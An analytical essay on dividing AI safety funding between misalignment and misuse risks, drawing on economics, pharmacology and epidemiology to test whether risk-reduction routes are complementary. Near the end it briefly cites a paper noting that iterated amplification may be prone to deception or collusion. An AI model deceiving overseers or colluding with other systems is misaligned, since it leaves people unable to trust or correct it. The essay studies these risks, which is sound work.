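Expected funding matters for the same reason. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of money for AI safety depends on two AI companies going public. If a funder expects much of this money to go to misalignment, slow misuse projects become more attractive now under the weakest-link rule, while their value in survival probability stays the same under the additive rule.

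### Specialists who cannot easily switch

Money can move between routes much more easily than expertise. Suppose a team of biosecurity researchers could lower misuse risk from 2% to 1%, but after retraining could lower misalignment risk only from 16% to 15.7%. Under the additive rule, staying would raise the chance of survival by 1 percentage point and switching would raise it by 0.3, so persuading the team to switch would forgo 0.7 points. Under the independent rule, staying would add 0.84 points and switching about 0.29. Under the weakest-link rule, staying would add nothing and switching would add 0.3 points.

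For independent risks, *A model about the effect of total existential risk on career choice* ranks careers the same way the complacency ratio of Elga and colleagues ranks spending. It favors the career with the highest d/(1 − p), where p is the risk the career addresses and d is how much the career would lower it. Its example assumes a 90% risk from AI and a 10% risk from biological threats. To be the better choice, a career in biological risk would then have to remove at least nine times as many percentage points of risk as a career in AI, because 1 − p is 0.9 for biological threats and 0.1 for AI.

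With a 16% risk from misalignment and a 2% risk from misuse, the required advantage is much smaller. To justify staying on misuse, a specialist has to remove only about 1.17 times as many percentage points from misuse as they could from misalignment (0.98/0.84). Under the additive rule, any advantage is enough. Under the weakest-link rule, even a specialist who could eliminate the misuse risk should switch if they could reduce the misalignment risk at all.

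People who are uncertain about the risks can still use the model's comparison by replacing each uncertain quantity with its average, provided the uncertainties are independent. A reader of the article questioned this assumption, because uncertainty about whether civilisation could recover from a collapse affects many risks at once. The author replied that uncertainties about AI and pandemics are probably unrelated. Independence is less plausible for two AI routes, because both depend on how capable the systems become and how careful their developers are.

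Specialists who cannot retrain at all should compare the value of their current work with that of whatever else they could do outside AI safety. They can't produce the eight points that a unit could gain on misalignment, so those points are irrelevant to them. Under the weakest-link rule, their work may still be worth continuing if misalignment has a good chance of improving before the danger arrives.

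### Funders who wait for each other

The discussion so far assumes that one funder controls the whole budget. If there are two, each may wait for the other to act, for reasons that depend on how their efforts combine.

Suppose two funders are each responsible for one route, and each route has a risk of 4%. Each funder will pay for a unit of work only if it raises survival by at least 1.5 percentage points. If the risks sum, each funder's unit raises survival by two points whatever the other does, so both pay without waiting.

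Under the weakest-link rule, a unit from one funder alone gains nothing, while a unit from each gains two points. Each funder will therefore pay if it expects the other to, and won't otherwise. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew attention to this kind of public good, in which the smallest contribution determines what everyone gets. Neither party gains by exceeding the other's effort. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, shows that there is a range of Nash equilibria, outcomes in which nobody can do better by changing only their own effort. The range runs from no effort up to the level that the less willing party would choose.

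Now suppose both funders work on the same route, which starts at 4%. The first unit gains two points and the second only one, so one funder will pay and the other won't. Each would prefer to keep its money and let the other pay. This is ordinary free riding, caused here by diminishing returns within the route. Varian finds that when efforts add up, only the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost contributes. Charitable funders may care about each other's money, which weakens the temptation to free ride. But even funders with identical goals can get stuck under the weakest-link rule, because neither achieves anything by acting alone.

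The best remedy therefore depends on the cause. Under the weakest-link rule, one funder should commit money publicly, since the other then has a reason to match it. Varian shows that when the parties act in sequence, only the best of the possible outcomes remains. On a shared route, going first can have the opposite effect, because a funder may publicly commit to spending nothing and leave someone else to pay. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had people play such games, contributing in sequence. As the theory predicts, free riding was lowest when the smallest contribution determined the result and highest when the largest did.

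A pooled fund can reduce free riding on one route, but it doesn't coordinate that route with the others. In February 2026, OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute. According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the pledge brought the fund to more than £27 million and pays for additional projects chosen through the existing selection process. Misuse funders can see how much money alignment research will get, but they have no obligation to match it.

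An organisation that covers several routes can coordinate its grants across them. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation's AI resilience programme includes both the safety of AI models and preparation for biological threats. If the foundation thought these two routes were complementary, it could approve a project in each, even if either project would look worthless alone.

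Separate funders can also wait for each other unnecessarily. Burnett (2006), in *Introductions of Invasive Species*, studies a milder "weaker link" case, in which contributions above the lowest still help, but less and less. The complementarity between independent AI routes is weaker still when the risks are small. With both routes at 4%, a funder who acts alone gains 1.92 points, compared with 1.96 after the other has acted. Waiting would make sense only if the funder had good reason to think the routes overlap far more than independent ones do.

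## What spending patterns and field data can show

A funder who wants to know whether two AI risk routes are complementary might look at how other people divide their money. Writers on charitable priorities have mostly done the reverse, starting with a belief about how causes combine and using it to recommend a budget.

### Arguments that causes multiply

Sam Bankman-Fried made the case with a fighting game in *Multiplicative Factors in Games and Cause Prioritization* (2015). The character with the larger product of health and damage per second is stronger, and a character starts with neither. The player has $100, and each dollar buys either a sword that adds 5 damage per second or a shield that adds 20 health. The best plan is to buy 50 of each. Spending half the money on each would still be best if swords cost more or did less damage, because the nth dollar spent on swords would still multiply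 damage by n/(n − 1).

Bankman-Fried then suggests that the expected value of the future is also the product of two factors, the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe and the goodness of the world that follows. The first factor covers several dangers, including AI, so he would start by assuming that each deserves comparable resources. He concedes that returns on most causes must eventually fall and that causes don't all start from zero.

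The best way to divide effort between routes depends heavily on the starting chance of surviving each risk. Suppose the chance of surviving misalignment is 84%, the chance of surviving misuse is 96%, the two are independent, and each unit of effort adds one percentage point to whichever chance it is spent on. By the complacency formula of Elga and colleagues, the first 12 units should all go to the misalignment route. So a small budget should go to one route here, even though the survival chances multiply.

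D_M_x (2018), in *When causes multiply*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, generalises the argument with the Cobb–Douglas production function. Economists use this formula to describe how labour L and capital C produce goods:

Y = A × L^α × C^β.

The exponents α and β are output elasticities. For example, if α is 0.5, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.5%. A small extra amount spent on labour raises output in proportion to α/L, and the same amount spent on capital raises it in proportion to β/C. The best split makes these equal, so L/C = α/β. With elasticities of 1 and 0.1, labour should get ten times as much as capital. D_M_x replaces labour and capital with economic and cultural progress, and recommends funding causes in proportion to their elasticities when their effects multiply.

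A ten-to-one split doesn't show that a funder believes in this product. The funder may instead believe that the benefits are additive and equal log L and 0.1 × log C. That sum is the logarithm of the product, so the same split maximizes both. *Concave and convex altruism* has a simpler counterexample. If two separate causes have the same curve with diminishing returns, an even split always does more good than an uneven one, purely because of the shape of the curves.

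The two funders with the ten-to-one split disagree about how doubling spending on capital affects the value of the next unit of labour. Under the Cobb–Douglas formula, that value is multiplied by 2^β, a rise of about 7% if β is 0.1, while under the additive formula it stays the same.

A concentrated budget is no more revealing. D_M_x admits that a small group of donors can hardly change how the world divides its money, so the group will often do best to give everything to the cause that currently needs it most, even if the causes' effects multiply each other.

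Carl Shulman, replying to the post, doubted that multiplication matters much for variables as large as world poverty or total extinction risk. He estimated that if donors reduced existential risk from 10% to 9%, an enormous achievement, donations to the Against Malaria Foundation might become more valuable by a fraction of a percent. The chance of survival would rise from 90% to 91%, a relative increase of only about 1.1%. He thought diminishing returns "a much more important consideration", because the cost of removing each further percentage point of risk is likely to grow many times over. D_M_x agreed.

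The halving curve and the independent rule support Shulman's comparison. As misuse risk falls from 16% to 2%, the number of units needed to remove the next percentage point rises from about 0.093 to one, or almost elevenfold. Reducing misalignment risk from 16% to 1% makes a point of misuse reduction only 18% more valuable. But Shulman gave no measurements, and the comparison fails if the routes overlap heavily. Under the weakest-link rule, the unit that cuts misuse risk from 2% to 1% would not reduce total risk while misalignment risk is 16%, but would reduce it by a full percentage point once misalignment risk is 1%.

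Shulman made an exception for variables that a group largely controls, such as its own recruitment and training. To find complementarity between causes, he would check whether work on one produces knowledge or a reputation that helps people working on another. In AI safety, tools that researchers build to monitor misaligned systems might also make it cheaper to catch malicious users. That would change the misuse risk curve even if the two risks were additive.

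A participant in a later online discussion applied the idea to research areas within AI safety. In the participant's view, alignment (giving a system the right goals) and robustness (making sure it keeps behaving well in unfamiliar conditions) are complements, so people probably have to solve both. The participant considered debate and amplification substitutes, so neglecting one does little harm. Both are ways to supervise systems that know more than their supervisors. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, while in amplification, a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants.

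The comment's only evidence is this account of what each method is for, and it includes no case in which progress on robustness made alignment research more useful. The classification also depends on unsettled details. If debate worked only for some dangerous questions and amplification only for others, a developer would need both, and they would be complements. Even if the classification is right, it mainly concerns ways of preventing misalignment, so it doesn't help a funder choose between misalignment and misuse.

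### Inferring complementarity from what people choose

Economists who study firms have the same problem but much more data. For example, a firm can let its middle managers make more decisions and can pay them according to financial results. In an adoption test, researchers check whether firms that do more of one also do more of the other, after allowing for the firms' circumstances. In a performance test, they check whether firms that do both earn more than the separate effects of the two practices would predict.

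Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, examined what tests for complementarity measure when firms choose their practices for reasons that researchers can't observe. They found plausible conditions under which several standard methods give biased answers. The direction of the bias depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the hidden returns to them are correlated. Different methods can be biased in the same direction, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right.

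Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, derive both tests from a single formula. If we leave out the random terms and apply it to a funder of AI safety, the value of the work after costs is

V = b1e1 + b2e2 + c·e1e2 − ½d1e1² − ½d2e2².

Here e1 is effort on misalignment and e2 is effort on misuse. The numbers b1 and b2 set how productive the first units of effort are, d1 and d2 represent diminishing returns, or rising costs, and c represents complementarity.

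Suppose d1 and d2 are both 2. A funder who thinks c is 0 and b1 and b2 are both 6 will spend three units on each route. A funder who thinks c is 1 and b1 and b2 are both 3 will do the same. The table shows how each funder would respond if only b1 rose by one, and if b1 and b2 each rose by one.

| Change | Additive funder: misalignment, misuse | Complementarity funder: misalignment, misuse |
|---|---|---|
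| None | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Misalignment work becomes more productive | 3.5, 3 | 3.67, 3.33 |
| Both kinds of work become more productive | 3.5, 3.5 | 4, 4 |

In the second row, news about misalignment alone makes the complementarity funder spend more on misuse too, while the additive funder's misuse spending stays the same. In the third row, both funders spend more on both routes. An observer who saw the two budgets rise together, and didn't know that both kinds of work had become more productive, could easily mistake the additive funder for one who believes in complementarity. Masschelein and Moers call this an omitted variable problem. Public alarm about AI could cause this problem by making good researchers easier to hire in every area.

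The second row also requires that the total budget can grow. If each funder's budget were fixed at six units, the news about misalignment would make both cut misuse spending, to 2.75 units for the additive funder and 2.83 for the other.

This kind of inference is compatible with Chambers and Echenique's result that a record of purchases alone can never rule out complementarity. Here the funder trades safety against money at a fixed rate, which fixes the scale of V, and the formula restricts the shape of the curves.

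Athey and Stern's remedy is to estimate productivity and adoption together, using something observable that affects what firms adopt but is unrelated to the hidden returns. For a safety funder, this might be a large bequest restricted to misalignment work. If the funder's misuse spending then rose, that would suggest it believes in complementarity, unless the bequest had simply freed up money it would otherwise have spent on misalignment.

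Spending on two inputs can also fail to move together even when they are strongly complementary. *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows that a firm may upgrade two extremely complementary inputs at different dates if each upgrade has a fixed cost. Similarly, a foundation might hire a misalignment team one year and a misuse team three years later because recruiting either team takes most of its staff's time.

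Dow, Philipson and Sala-i-Martin's 1999 work on competing causes of death included a test of this general kind, using data on vaccination against neonatal tetanus, which the World Health Organization promoted through its Expanded Programme on Immunization. If a newborn is less likely to die of tetanus, its parents have more reason to protect it from other dangers. The vaccine shouldn't affect birth weight directly, so heavier babies would suggest that mothers took better care of themselves during pregnancy. Dow and colleagues reported higher birth weights where mothers had received the vaccine.

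The result fits their theory, but a mother who gets a vaccine at a clinic may also get advice, food supplements or other care there. Women who seek out vaccination may also differ from those who don't. Even without these problems, the result would show how parents respond to a lower risk of tetanus, not how much the extra care adds to a child's chance of survival.

An adoption test shows what funders believe about complementarity. Their choices are evidence of whether the routes are actually complementary only if they have had some way to learn. Firms can see their profits and drop practices that lose money, but people trying to prevent an AI catastrophe never observe the probability of survival, so they could divide their money badly for years without finding out.

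### When a curve looks like an interaction

A performance test compares results directly, but it works only if some people choose badly. Masschelein and Moers show that if every firm picks the best combination of practices for its circumstances, those circumstances completely determine its profit, and the practices add no further information.

Masschelein and Moers simulated samples of 300 firms. Each firm tried between 2 and 64 random combinations of two practices and kept the most profitable. The adoption test could detect real complementarity even when firms had tried few combinations, and it didn't produce too many false positives. The performance test produced too many however many combinations firms tried, and it became worse at detecting real complementarity as they tried more. Masschelein and Moers therefore prefer the adoption test for most field data. This preference doesn't carry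 over to AI safety funders, because the simulated firms learn from profits and funders can't.

Performance tests have another weakness that is especially relevant here, because it makes diminishing returns look like an interaction between routes. Researchers commonly fit the regression

y = a + b·e1 + c·e2 + d·e1e2,

where y is the result and d is meant to measure the interaction. Suppose the routes are actually additive, with diminishing returns on each:

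y = b1e1 + b2e2 − k(e1² + e2²).

The regression has no squared terms, so the product e1e2 partly stands in for them if the two efforts are correlated. To keep the algebra short, measure each effort as a deviation from its average, in standard deviations, and suppose that the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. The product then has a covariance of 2ρ with each square and a variance of 1 + ρ². With plenty of data, the regression will estimate

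d = −4kρ/(1 + ρ²),

although the true interaction is zero. If ρ is 0.5, the estimate is −1.6k, and the routes look like substitutes. If ρ is −0.5, the estimate is +1.6k, and they look like complements.

Negative correlations are what a fixed budget produces. In the extreme case, every observation is a split of the same budget B. Since (e1 + e2)² = B², it follows that

−k(e1² + e2²) = 2k·e1e2 − kB².

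The left side is pure diminishing returns, and the right side is pure complementarity plus a constant. If a budget of four units is split three and one, both sides equal −10k, and they are also equal for every other split. No statistical method can tell the two explanations apart using data from a single total budget, so researchers would need cases with different total budgets.

A real interaction can also appear with the wrong sign. *Misleading Interaction and Curvilinear Terms* (Ganzach, 1997) reports a simulation in which the true interaction was −1, the squared terms had coefficients of +1, and the inputs had a correlation of 0.7. The estimated interaction was positive and significant in all 500 runs that omitted the squares. According to the formula, omitting them adds about 1.88 to the estimate, which turns −1 into about +0.88.

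Ganzach found the same reversal in survey data on 7,748 young Americans. He expected the better-educated parent to have more influence on how much education a child hoped to get, so that one parent's education would partly substitute for the other's. When the model left out the squares of each parent's education, the estimated interaction was +0.017, as if the parents' education were complementary. Adding the squares changed the estimate to −0.012, which was negative as he had predicted.

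The obvious remedy is to include squared terms, but it can be hard to choose between a square and a product. In *Assessing Spurious "Moderator Effects"*, Lubinski and Humphreys (1990) used data on 400,000 people to test whether mathematical and spatial ability reinforce each other in learning advanced mathematics. A product term suggested that they do, but the interaction disappeared once the analysis also allowed squares, because the square of mathematical ability accounted for the pattern. Lubinski and Humphreys recommended comparing the square and product effects and keeping the model with the stronger one.

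MacCallum and Mar (1995), in *Distinguishing Between Moderator and Quadratic Effects in Multiple-Regression*, show that this comparison favours the interaction when the inputs are highly correlated, because measurement error affects squares and products differently. For example, suppose two normally distributed measures have a correlation of 0.7, and 80% of the variation in each is real and the rest is error. About 76% of the variation in their product is then real, but only 64% of the variation in each square. A false interaction might therefore show up more clearly than the true curve. They add that the bias is worst at correlations that may be higher than those in many studies.

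In 2019, Jens Hainmueller, Jonathan Mummolo and Yiqing Xu proposed a different tool, the binning estimator, which is now common in political science. It divides the data into cases with low, medium and high values of one input, and estimates the effect of the other input in each group. This helps when an interaction doesn't follow a straight line. But Uri Simonsohn points out on the blog Data Colada that the estimator still assumes straight-line effects within each group. In his example, the result depends only on the square of one input, and that input has a correlation of 0.5 with a second input that has no effect. Both ordinary regression and the binning estimator find an interaction that doesn't exist.

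Simonsohn recommends generalised additive models, which estimate the shape of each curve from the data. In *Interacting With Curves*, he reports that the false-positive rate can reach 100% in realistic situations when researchers assume straight lines. He also tested the binning estimator on 300 simulated scenarios with curves but no interaction, and its false-positive rate exceeded 70% in several of them. Hainmueller and colleagues had also suggested generalised additive models for drawing graphs. Mummolo and Xu have since replied to the criticism with two other researchers.

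Flexible curves are a better remedy than squared terms if the true curve isn't quadratic, as is the case for a halving curve. Matuschek and Kliegl (2017) generalize the problem to curves of any shape and to inputs that depend on each other in any way, and propose a test for apparent interactions that could be due to curves in the effects of individual inputs. None of these methods helps if efforts always add up to the same budget, because the data then contain no case in which one effort changed while the other stayed the same.

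### What records of AI safety spending leave out

Public announcements about AI safety funding give amounts and broad purposes. OpenAI's pledge to The Alignment Project, for example, shows that some alignment researchers have more money, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme shows that one organisation funds more than one route. Neither shows what the next grant on either route would achieve.

Even a complete yearly record of money and staff by route would have most of the problems of an adoption test. A few large funders make many of the decisions, and they read the same news, so budgets for different routes could rise together without any complementarity. Funders also respond to one another. If a donor earmarks $10 million for misuse, a more flexible funder may move $10 million from misuse to misalignment, leaving the total for misuse unchanged. Someone who saw only the first donor's grants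 would then overestimate the growth in work on misuse.

Spending is also hard to sort by route. Monitoring can lower the risk from both routes, so an accountant would have to assign a monitoring team's salaries to one route or divide them arbitrarily.

Low spending also doesn't show that a route is a good place for the next grant. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact?* argues that diminishing returns alone don't guarantee higher returns for causes with less money. For example, suppose there are two additive routes, and each unit of effort halves the risk from the route it is spent on. One route started at 16% and has received three units, so it is now at 2%, and the next unit would remove one percentage point. The other started at 1% and has received nothing, so its first unit would remove half a point.

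The biggest gap is in outcome data, because a performance test requires a measure of how the chance of catastrophe changed after the spending. Researchers could use a substitute, such as safety test scores, but scores capped at 100 level off as systems approach the top. If efforts across routes are correlated, that curvature could also produce a false interaction between the routes.

### How Jones's model represents returns

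To calculate how much the United States should spend on AI safety, Jones had to choose numbers for the returns to that spending. In his baseline, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending equal to one year's GDP removes half of the removable part. The first year's worth of GDP therefore lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and the second lowers it to 0.625%. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP each year for ten years, which leaves a risk of about 0.67%.

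Some of Jones's inputs rest on data. He compares the value US government agencies commonly place on a statistical life, around $10 million, with average consumption of about $56,000 a year. For the size of the risk, he cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimates were 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and takes 1% as a cautious figure.

Jones has no comparable evidence for what spending achieves, and he assumes the exponential shape of the risk curve. In his simulations, the removable share of the risk ranges from 0 to 100%, with every value equally likely, and spending a year's GDP would eliminate between 0 and 99% of that removable part. Across 10 million simulations, the best level of spending averages 8.1% of GDP, but it is zero in about a third of them.

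This uncertainty is a particular problem for someone considering more work on a strong route. The table keeps the risk at 1%, with half of it removable, and varies only how much of the removable part each year's worth of GDP eliminates.

| Share of removable risk eliminated by a year's GDP | Risk removed by the first year's worth | Risk removed by the third year's worth |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.10 points | 0.064 points |
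| 50% | 0.25 points | 0.063 points |
| 80% | 0.40 points | 0.016 points |

Spending that is more effective removes more risk at first. By the third year's worth of spending, the most effective kind removes the least risk, because little removable risk is left. Evidence that early safety work succeeded therefore wouldn't settle whether later work is worth funding, even if the routes were known to be additive.

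Jones's model can't show whether misuse and misalignment are complementary, because it combines them into a single extinction risk with a single curve. Jones notes that non-AI risks could be included through the discount factor, lowering the value of the future, and compares this with Dow and colleagues' work on competing risks. He expects this to make little difference because he thinks those risks are small.

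## Tests that change effort on two routes

Instead of inferring complementarity from past spending, researchers could change the effort on each route separately and measure the overall risk each time.

### Four conditions and a proof

The simplest test has one misalignment project, one misuse project and four conditions: neither project, the misalignment project alone, the misuse project alone, and both. Let S00, S10, S01 and S11 be the survival probabilities in these conditions, with the first digit standing for the misalignment project and the second for the misuse project. The interaction contrast is

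S11 − S10 − S01 + S00.

This equals (S11 − S10) − (S01 − S00), the difference between the misuse project's gains with and without the misalignment project. The name comes from epidemiology. *Attributing Effects to Interactions* (VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2014) applies the same formula to the risk of a disease. Using risk instead of survival reverses the sign, so complementary projects have a negative contrast in risk.

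For additive routes the contrast is always zero. Let the misalignment project raise effort from a to a′, and the misuse project raise it from b to b′. If the risks sum, the gain from the misuse project before any misalignment work is

[1 − r1(a) − r2(b′)] − [1 − r1(a) − r2(b)] = r2(b) − r2(b′).

The misalignment risk r1(a) cancels. After the misalignment project, r1(a′) cancels in the same way, and the gain is again r2(b) − r2(b′). The difference between the two gains is therefore zero. This holds whatever the shapes of the two risk curves, including straight lines, halving curves and curves with a floor.

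A contrast other than zero therefore rules out additive routes, provided each project affects only its own route. A contrast of zero is weaker evidence that routes are additive, because it can also occur when they aren't. Suppose the weakest-link rule holds, misalignment risk is 16% and misuse risk is 2%. One project lowers misalignment risk to 12% and the other lowers misuse risk to 1%. Misalignment remains the worst route with or without either project, so the misuse project never improves survival and the contrast is zero. Researchers could still tell that the routes aren't additive if they also measured misuse risk by itself, because with additive routes the one-point reduction would have raised survival by one point.

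Chance error is a practical difficulty because the contrast combines the errors of four measurements. In the earlier example, with two routes at 10% risk each and projects that halve those risks, researchers would need about 500 independent runs per condition to make the contrast twice its standard error under the weakest-link rule, 28,000 under the shared race and 310,000 under independent routes. A trial of moderate size could detect a weakest link but couldn't tell independent routes from additive ones when the risks are this small, which is also when the difference matters least to a funder.

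### A second dose on one route

Researchers can measure the interaction between routes with four conditions, but to measure diminishing returns they need at least one more, with a second unit of effort on the same route. The table adds a second unit of misuse work both with and without the misalignment project. Its figures are survival probabilities in three imaginary worlds.

| Condition | Additive, diminishing returns | Independent, constant returns | Independent, diminishing returns |
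|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| One misuse unit | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Two misuse units | 35% | 40% | 35% |
| Misalignment project | 32% | 32% | 32% |
| Misalignment project and one misuse unit | 42% | 48% | 48% |
| Misalignment project and two misuse units | 47% | 64% | 56% |
| **Second misuse unit's gain minus the first's, without the misalignment project** | −5 points | 0 | −5 points |
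| **Interaction contrast for one misuse unit** | 0 | +6 points | +6 points |

In the first world, total risk is the sum of misalignment risk and misuse risk. The misalignment project cuts misalignment risk from 60% to 48%, and misuse risk falls from 20% to 10% and then to 5%. In the other two worlds, the misalignment project raises the chance of escaping misalignment from 50% to 80%. The chance of escaping misuse rises from 40% to 60%, and then to 80% in the world with constant returns or 70% in the one with diminishing returns.

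Testing one unit of each kind of work separately gives the same results in all three worlds. Adding a second misuse unit reveals diminishing returns, and testing both kinds of work together reveals complementarity. Both tests are needed because the third world has both properties.

Misuse effort has to start at the same level in the tests with and without the misalignment project. If researchers tested the first misuse unit without the project and the second with it, they would find gains of 10 points and 8 points in the third world. They might then conclude that the projects are substitutes, even though the misalignment project makes each misuse unit 60% more valuable.

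The second unit of effort can also mislead researchers who look only at overall survival. Under the weakest-link rule, if misalignment risk stays at 10% while each unit cuts misuse risk by four points, from 16% to 12% to 8%, the overall risk falls by four points and then by only two, because misalignment has become the worst route. Measuring misuse risk separately would show that returns on that route were constant.

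### Drugs that seem to interact with themselves

Pharmacologists have argued about the same confusion for most of a century. When two drugs together kill more cells than either does alone, pharmacologists can only tell whether the drugs interact by comparing the result with how many cells they would be expected to kill without interacting.

Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, compare the two main answers. In Bliss independence, each drug acts like a separate chance of killing the cell. If the drugs alone kill fractions y1 and y2, the expected result is

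y = y1 + y2 − y1y2.

Two drugs that each kill half the cells should together kill 75%. Loewe additivity treats the drugs as if one were a diluted form of the other. Let x1 and x2 be the doses in the mixture, and let X1 and X2 be the doses that would each produce the effect y alone. If the drugs don't interact, then

x1/X1 + x2/X2 = 1.

Half of the dose needed from one drug plus half of the dose needed from the other should then produce the full effect.

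A thought experiment called the sham experiment shows how Loewe additivity and Bliss independence differ. Someone means to add a second drug but accidentally adds another dose of the first. A drug can't interact with itself, so a good test should find no interaction. Loewe additivity always passes, because it predicts the effect of the doubled dose. Bliss independence usually fails because of the shape of the drug's dose-response curve.

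Pharmacologists often describe that curve with the Hill equation. A dose x, measured in multiples of the dose that kills half the cells, kills a fraction x^h/(1 + x^h) of them, where the Hill slope h sets how steep the curve is. A dose of x = 1 kills 50% at any slope, so Bliss independence predicts 75% for two such doses.

| Hill slope | Killed by two doses of the same drug | Difference from the Bliss prediction |
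|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | −16 points |
| 1 | 67% | −8 points |
| 2 | 80% | +5 points |
| 4 | 94% | +19 points |

Under the Bliss method, a drug combined with itself appears to work against itself when its curve is flat and to reinforce itself when its curve is steep. To measure how often this would mislead researchers, Twarog, Connelly and Shelat (2020), in *A critical evaluation of methods to interpret drug combinations*, simulated 1,000 screens of eight drugs that were additive in Loewe's sense. Even a researcher who had calibrated the method on drugs combined with themselves would have classed as antagonistic nearly 40% of the pairs in which both slopes were below 1. When the calibration used only drugs with steep curves, the figure was over 90% for some of the flattest pairs. They found the same tendency in real data on 22,410 combinations of cancer drugs, where the Bliss score correlated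 at 0.57 with the product of the two drugs' slopes.

Adding the effects is no safer. Sinyavskiy, Chmelyuk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Combination Cancer Therapy and Reference Models for Assessing Drug Synergy in Glioblastoma* that comparing a mixture's effect with the sum of the separate effects assumes straight dose-response lines. If the drugs are identical, this comparison shows synergy where the curve bends upwards and antagonism where it bends downwards. They also warn against inferring synergy because a combination's effect is statistically significant (p = 0.049) and its components' effects are just short of significance (p = 0.051).

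This is consistent with the proof that the interaction contrast is zero for additive routes, because the proof assumes that the two projects work on different curves, while both doses in the sham experiment are on the same one. A funder would make the equivalent mistake by treating two misuse grants as work on two routes. If misuse risk starts at 16% and each grant halves it, either grant alone removes eight percentage points and both together remove 12. The interaction contrast is −4 points, which equals the four points the second grant removes minus the eight the first removes, so here it measures diminishing returns within one route.

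The −4 points are still real, because a funder who has paid for one grant will gain less from the other. The funder's only mistake would be to attribute this to how the routes combine. Researchers can guard against that mistake by measuring the risk on each route in all four conditions, which would show that both grants lower the risk on the same route.

Pharmacologists still disagree about which model to use. In 1992, a group meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed only that researchers should name the model they use. Tang and colleagues, citing M. C. Berenbaum's 1989 review, say the two models usually predict different responses. They also report that researchers tend to favour whichever model predicts the weaker response, since that makes synergy easier to find. They would call a result strong synergy only if it exceeds both predictions.

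Others doubt that the sham experiment is a fair test. *Statistical determination of synergy based on Bliss definition of drugs independence* defends Bliss on the grounds that nobody in practice splits one drug into two doses and tests it against itself. Wooten, Meyer and colleagues (2021) go further in *MuSyC is a consensus framework that unifies multi-drug synergy metrics*, arguing that methods which pass the test exaggerate synergy for drugs with flat curves. *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, a review of antibiotics, concludes that each model suits particular assumptions about how the drugs act and neither works everywhere.

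A funder can avoid much of this argument over what "no interaction" should mean. The funder wants to know how much one project changes another's gain in survival probability, and the contrast measures that directly. By Bliss's definition, for example, the independent request filter and monitoring team described earlier don't interact, but funding one still reduced the gain from the other by 25 percentage points.

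### Why epidemiologists subtract risks

Epidemiologists who study two causes of a disease can compare risks by subtraction or by division. VanderWeele and Knol (2014) illustrate the choice with lung cancer data in *A Tutorial on Interaction*.

| | No asbestos exposure | Asbestos exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Non-smoker | 0.11% | 0.67% |
| Smoker | 0.95% | 4.50% |

The contrast in risk is 4.50 − 0.95 − 0.67 + 0.11, or about +3 percentage points, so the two exposures together raise risk by much more than the sum of their separate effects. The interaction has the opposite sign when risks are compared as ratios. Smoking alone multiplies the risk by about 8.6 and asbestos alone by 6.1, but together they multiply it by 41, which is less than 8.6 × 6.1, or about 52.

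VanderWeele and Knol recommend always examining the difference, because it shows where an intervention would help more people. Removing asbestos exposure would prevent about 355 cancers among 10,000 exposed smokers and 56 among 10,000 exposed non-smokers, if the exposure caused the whole difference in risk. In another of their examples, a drug raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one group and from 4% to 9% in another. Giving 100 doses to the first group cures three more people and giving them to the second cures five more, although the first group has the higher ratio. *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction* (Thompson and Zhao, 2020) quotes a 2007 statement on reporting epidemiological studies, which describes a consensus that absolute risks are more appropriate for public health decisions. This agrees with the earlier case for measuring gains in survival probability.

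In the cancer example, smoking and asbestos make each other more harmful, so removing one is a substitute for removing the other. Removing asbestos prevents far fewer cancers among people who have already given up smoking. Preventing misalignment and preventing misuse would also be substitutes if catastrophe needed both, as when a misaligned system can escape only with a malicious person's help, because stopping either would be enough. Work on separate routes becomes complementary when each route could cause the catastrophe without the other.

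Data from four planned conditions can be analyzed with a linear model of risk, which Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) describe as an easy way to test for departures from additivity. If each project is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, the coefficient on the product of the two is the interaction contrast. Omitting a squared term can't bias this coefficient, as it can in data on unplanned spending, because squaring 0 or 1 doesn't change it.

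Researchers need to change effort on both routes themselves. *Recommendations for presenting analyses of effect modification and interaction* (Knol and VanderWeele, 2012) distinguishes interaction, which concerns the effects of two interventions, from effect modification, which concerns how the effect of one intervention varies between groups. Suppose a misuse filter works better at companies with strong alignment teams. A funder could use that result to decide where to install the filter, but it doesn't show that hiring an alignment team would make the filter work better, since those companies may also have better engineers.

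### Safety measures applied singly and together

Two recent AI papers show what such a test would need. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask which of seven alignment techniques would fail under the same conditions. The techniques include training a model on people's ratings of its answers, and the seven conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Dung and Mai use arguments to judge whether each condition threatens each technique.

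The three techniques that fit most easily into current training methods share almost all their weaknesses. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate between AI systems with representation engineering, which alters the internal patterns that drive a model's behaviour. The only condition that clearly threatens both is dangerous generalisation from alignment training, which is a problem for six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai call the analysis exploratory, and some entries in their table are uncertain. For example, they list no problems with deception or collusion for iterated amplification in the table, but write in the text that it may be prone to both.

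To show why shared weaknesses matter, they imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time, where disaster happens only if all ten fail. The chance of disaster is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if they are perfectly correlated.

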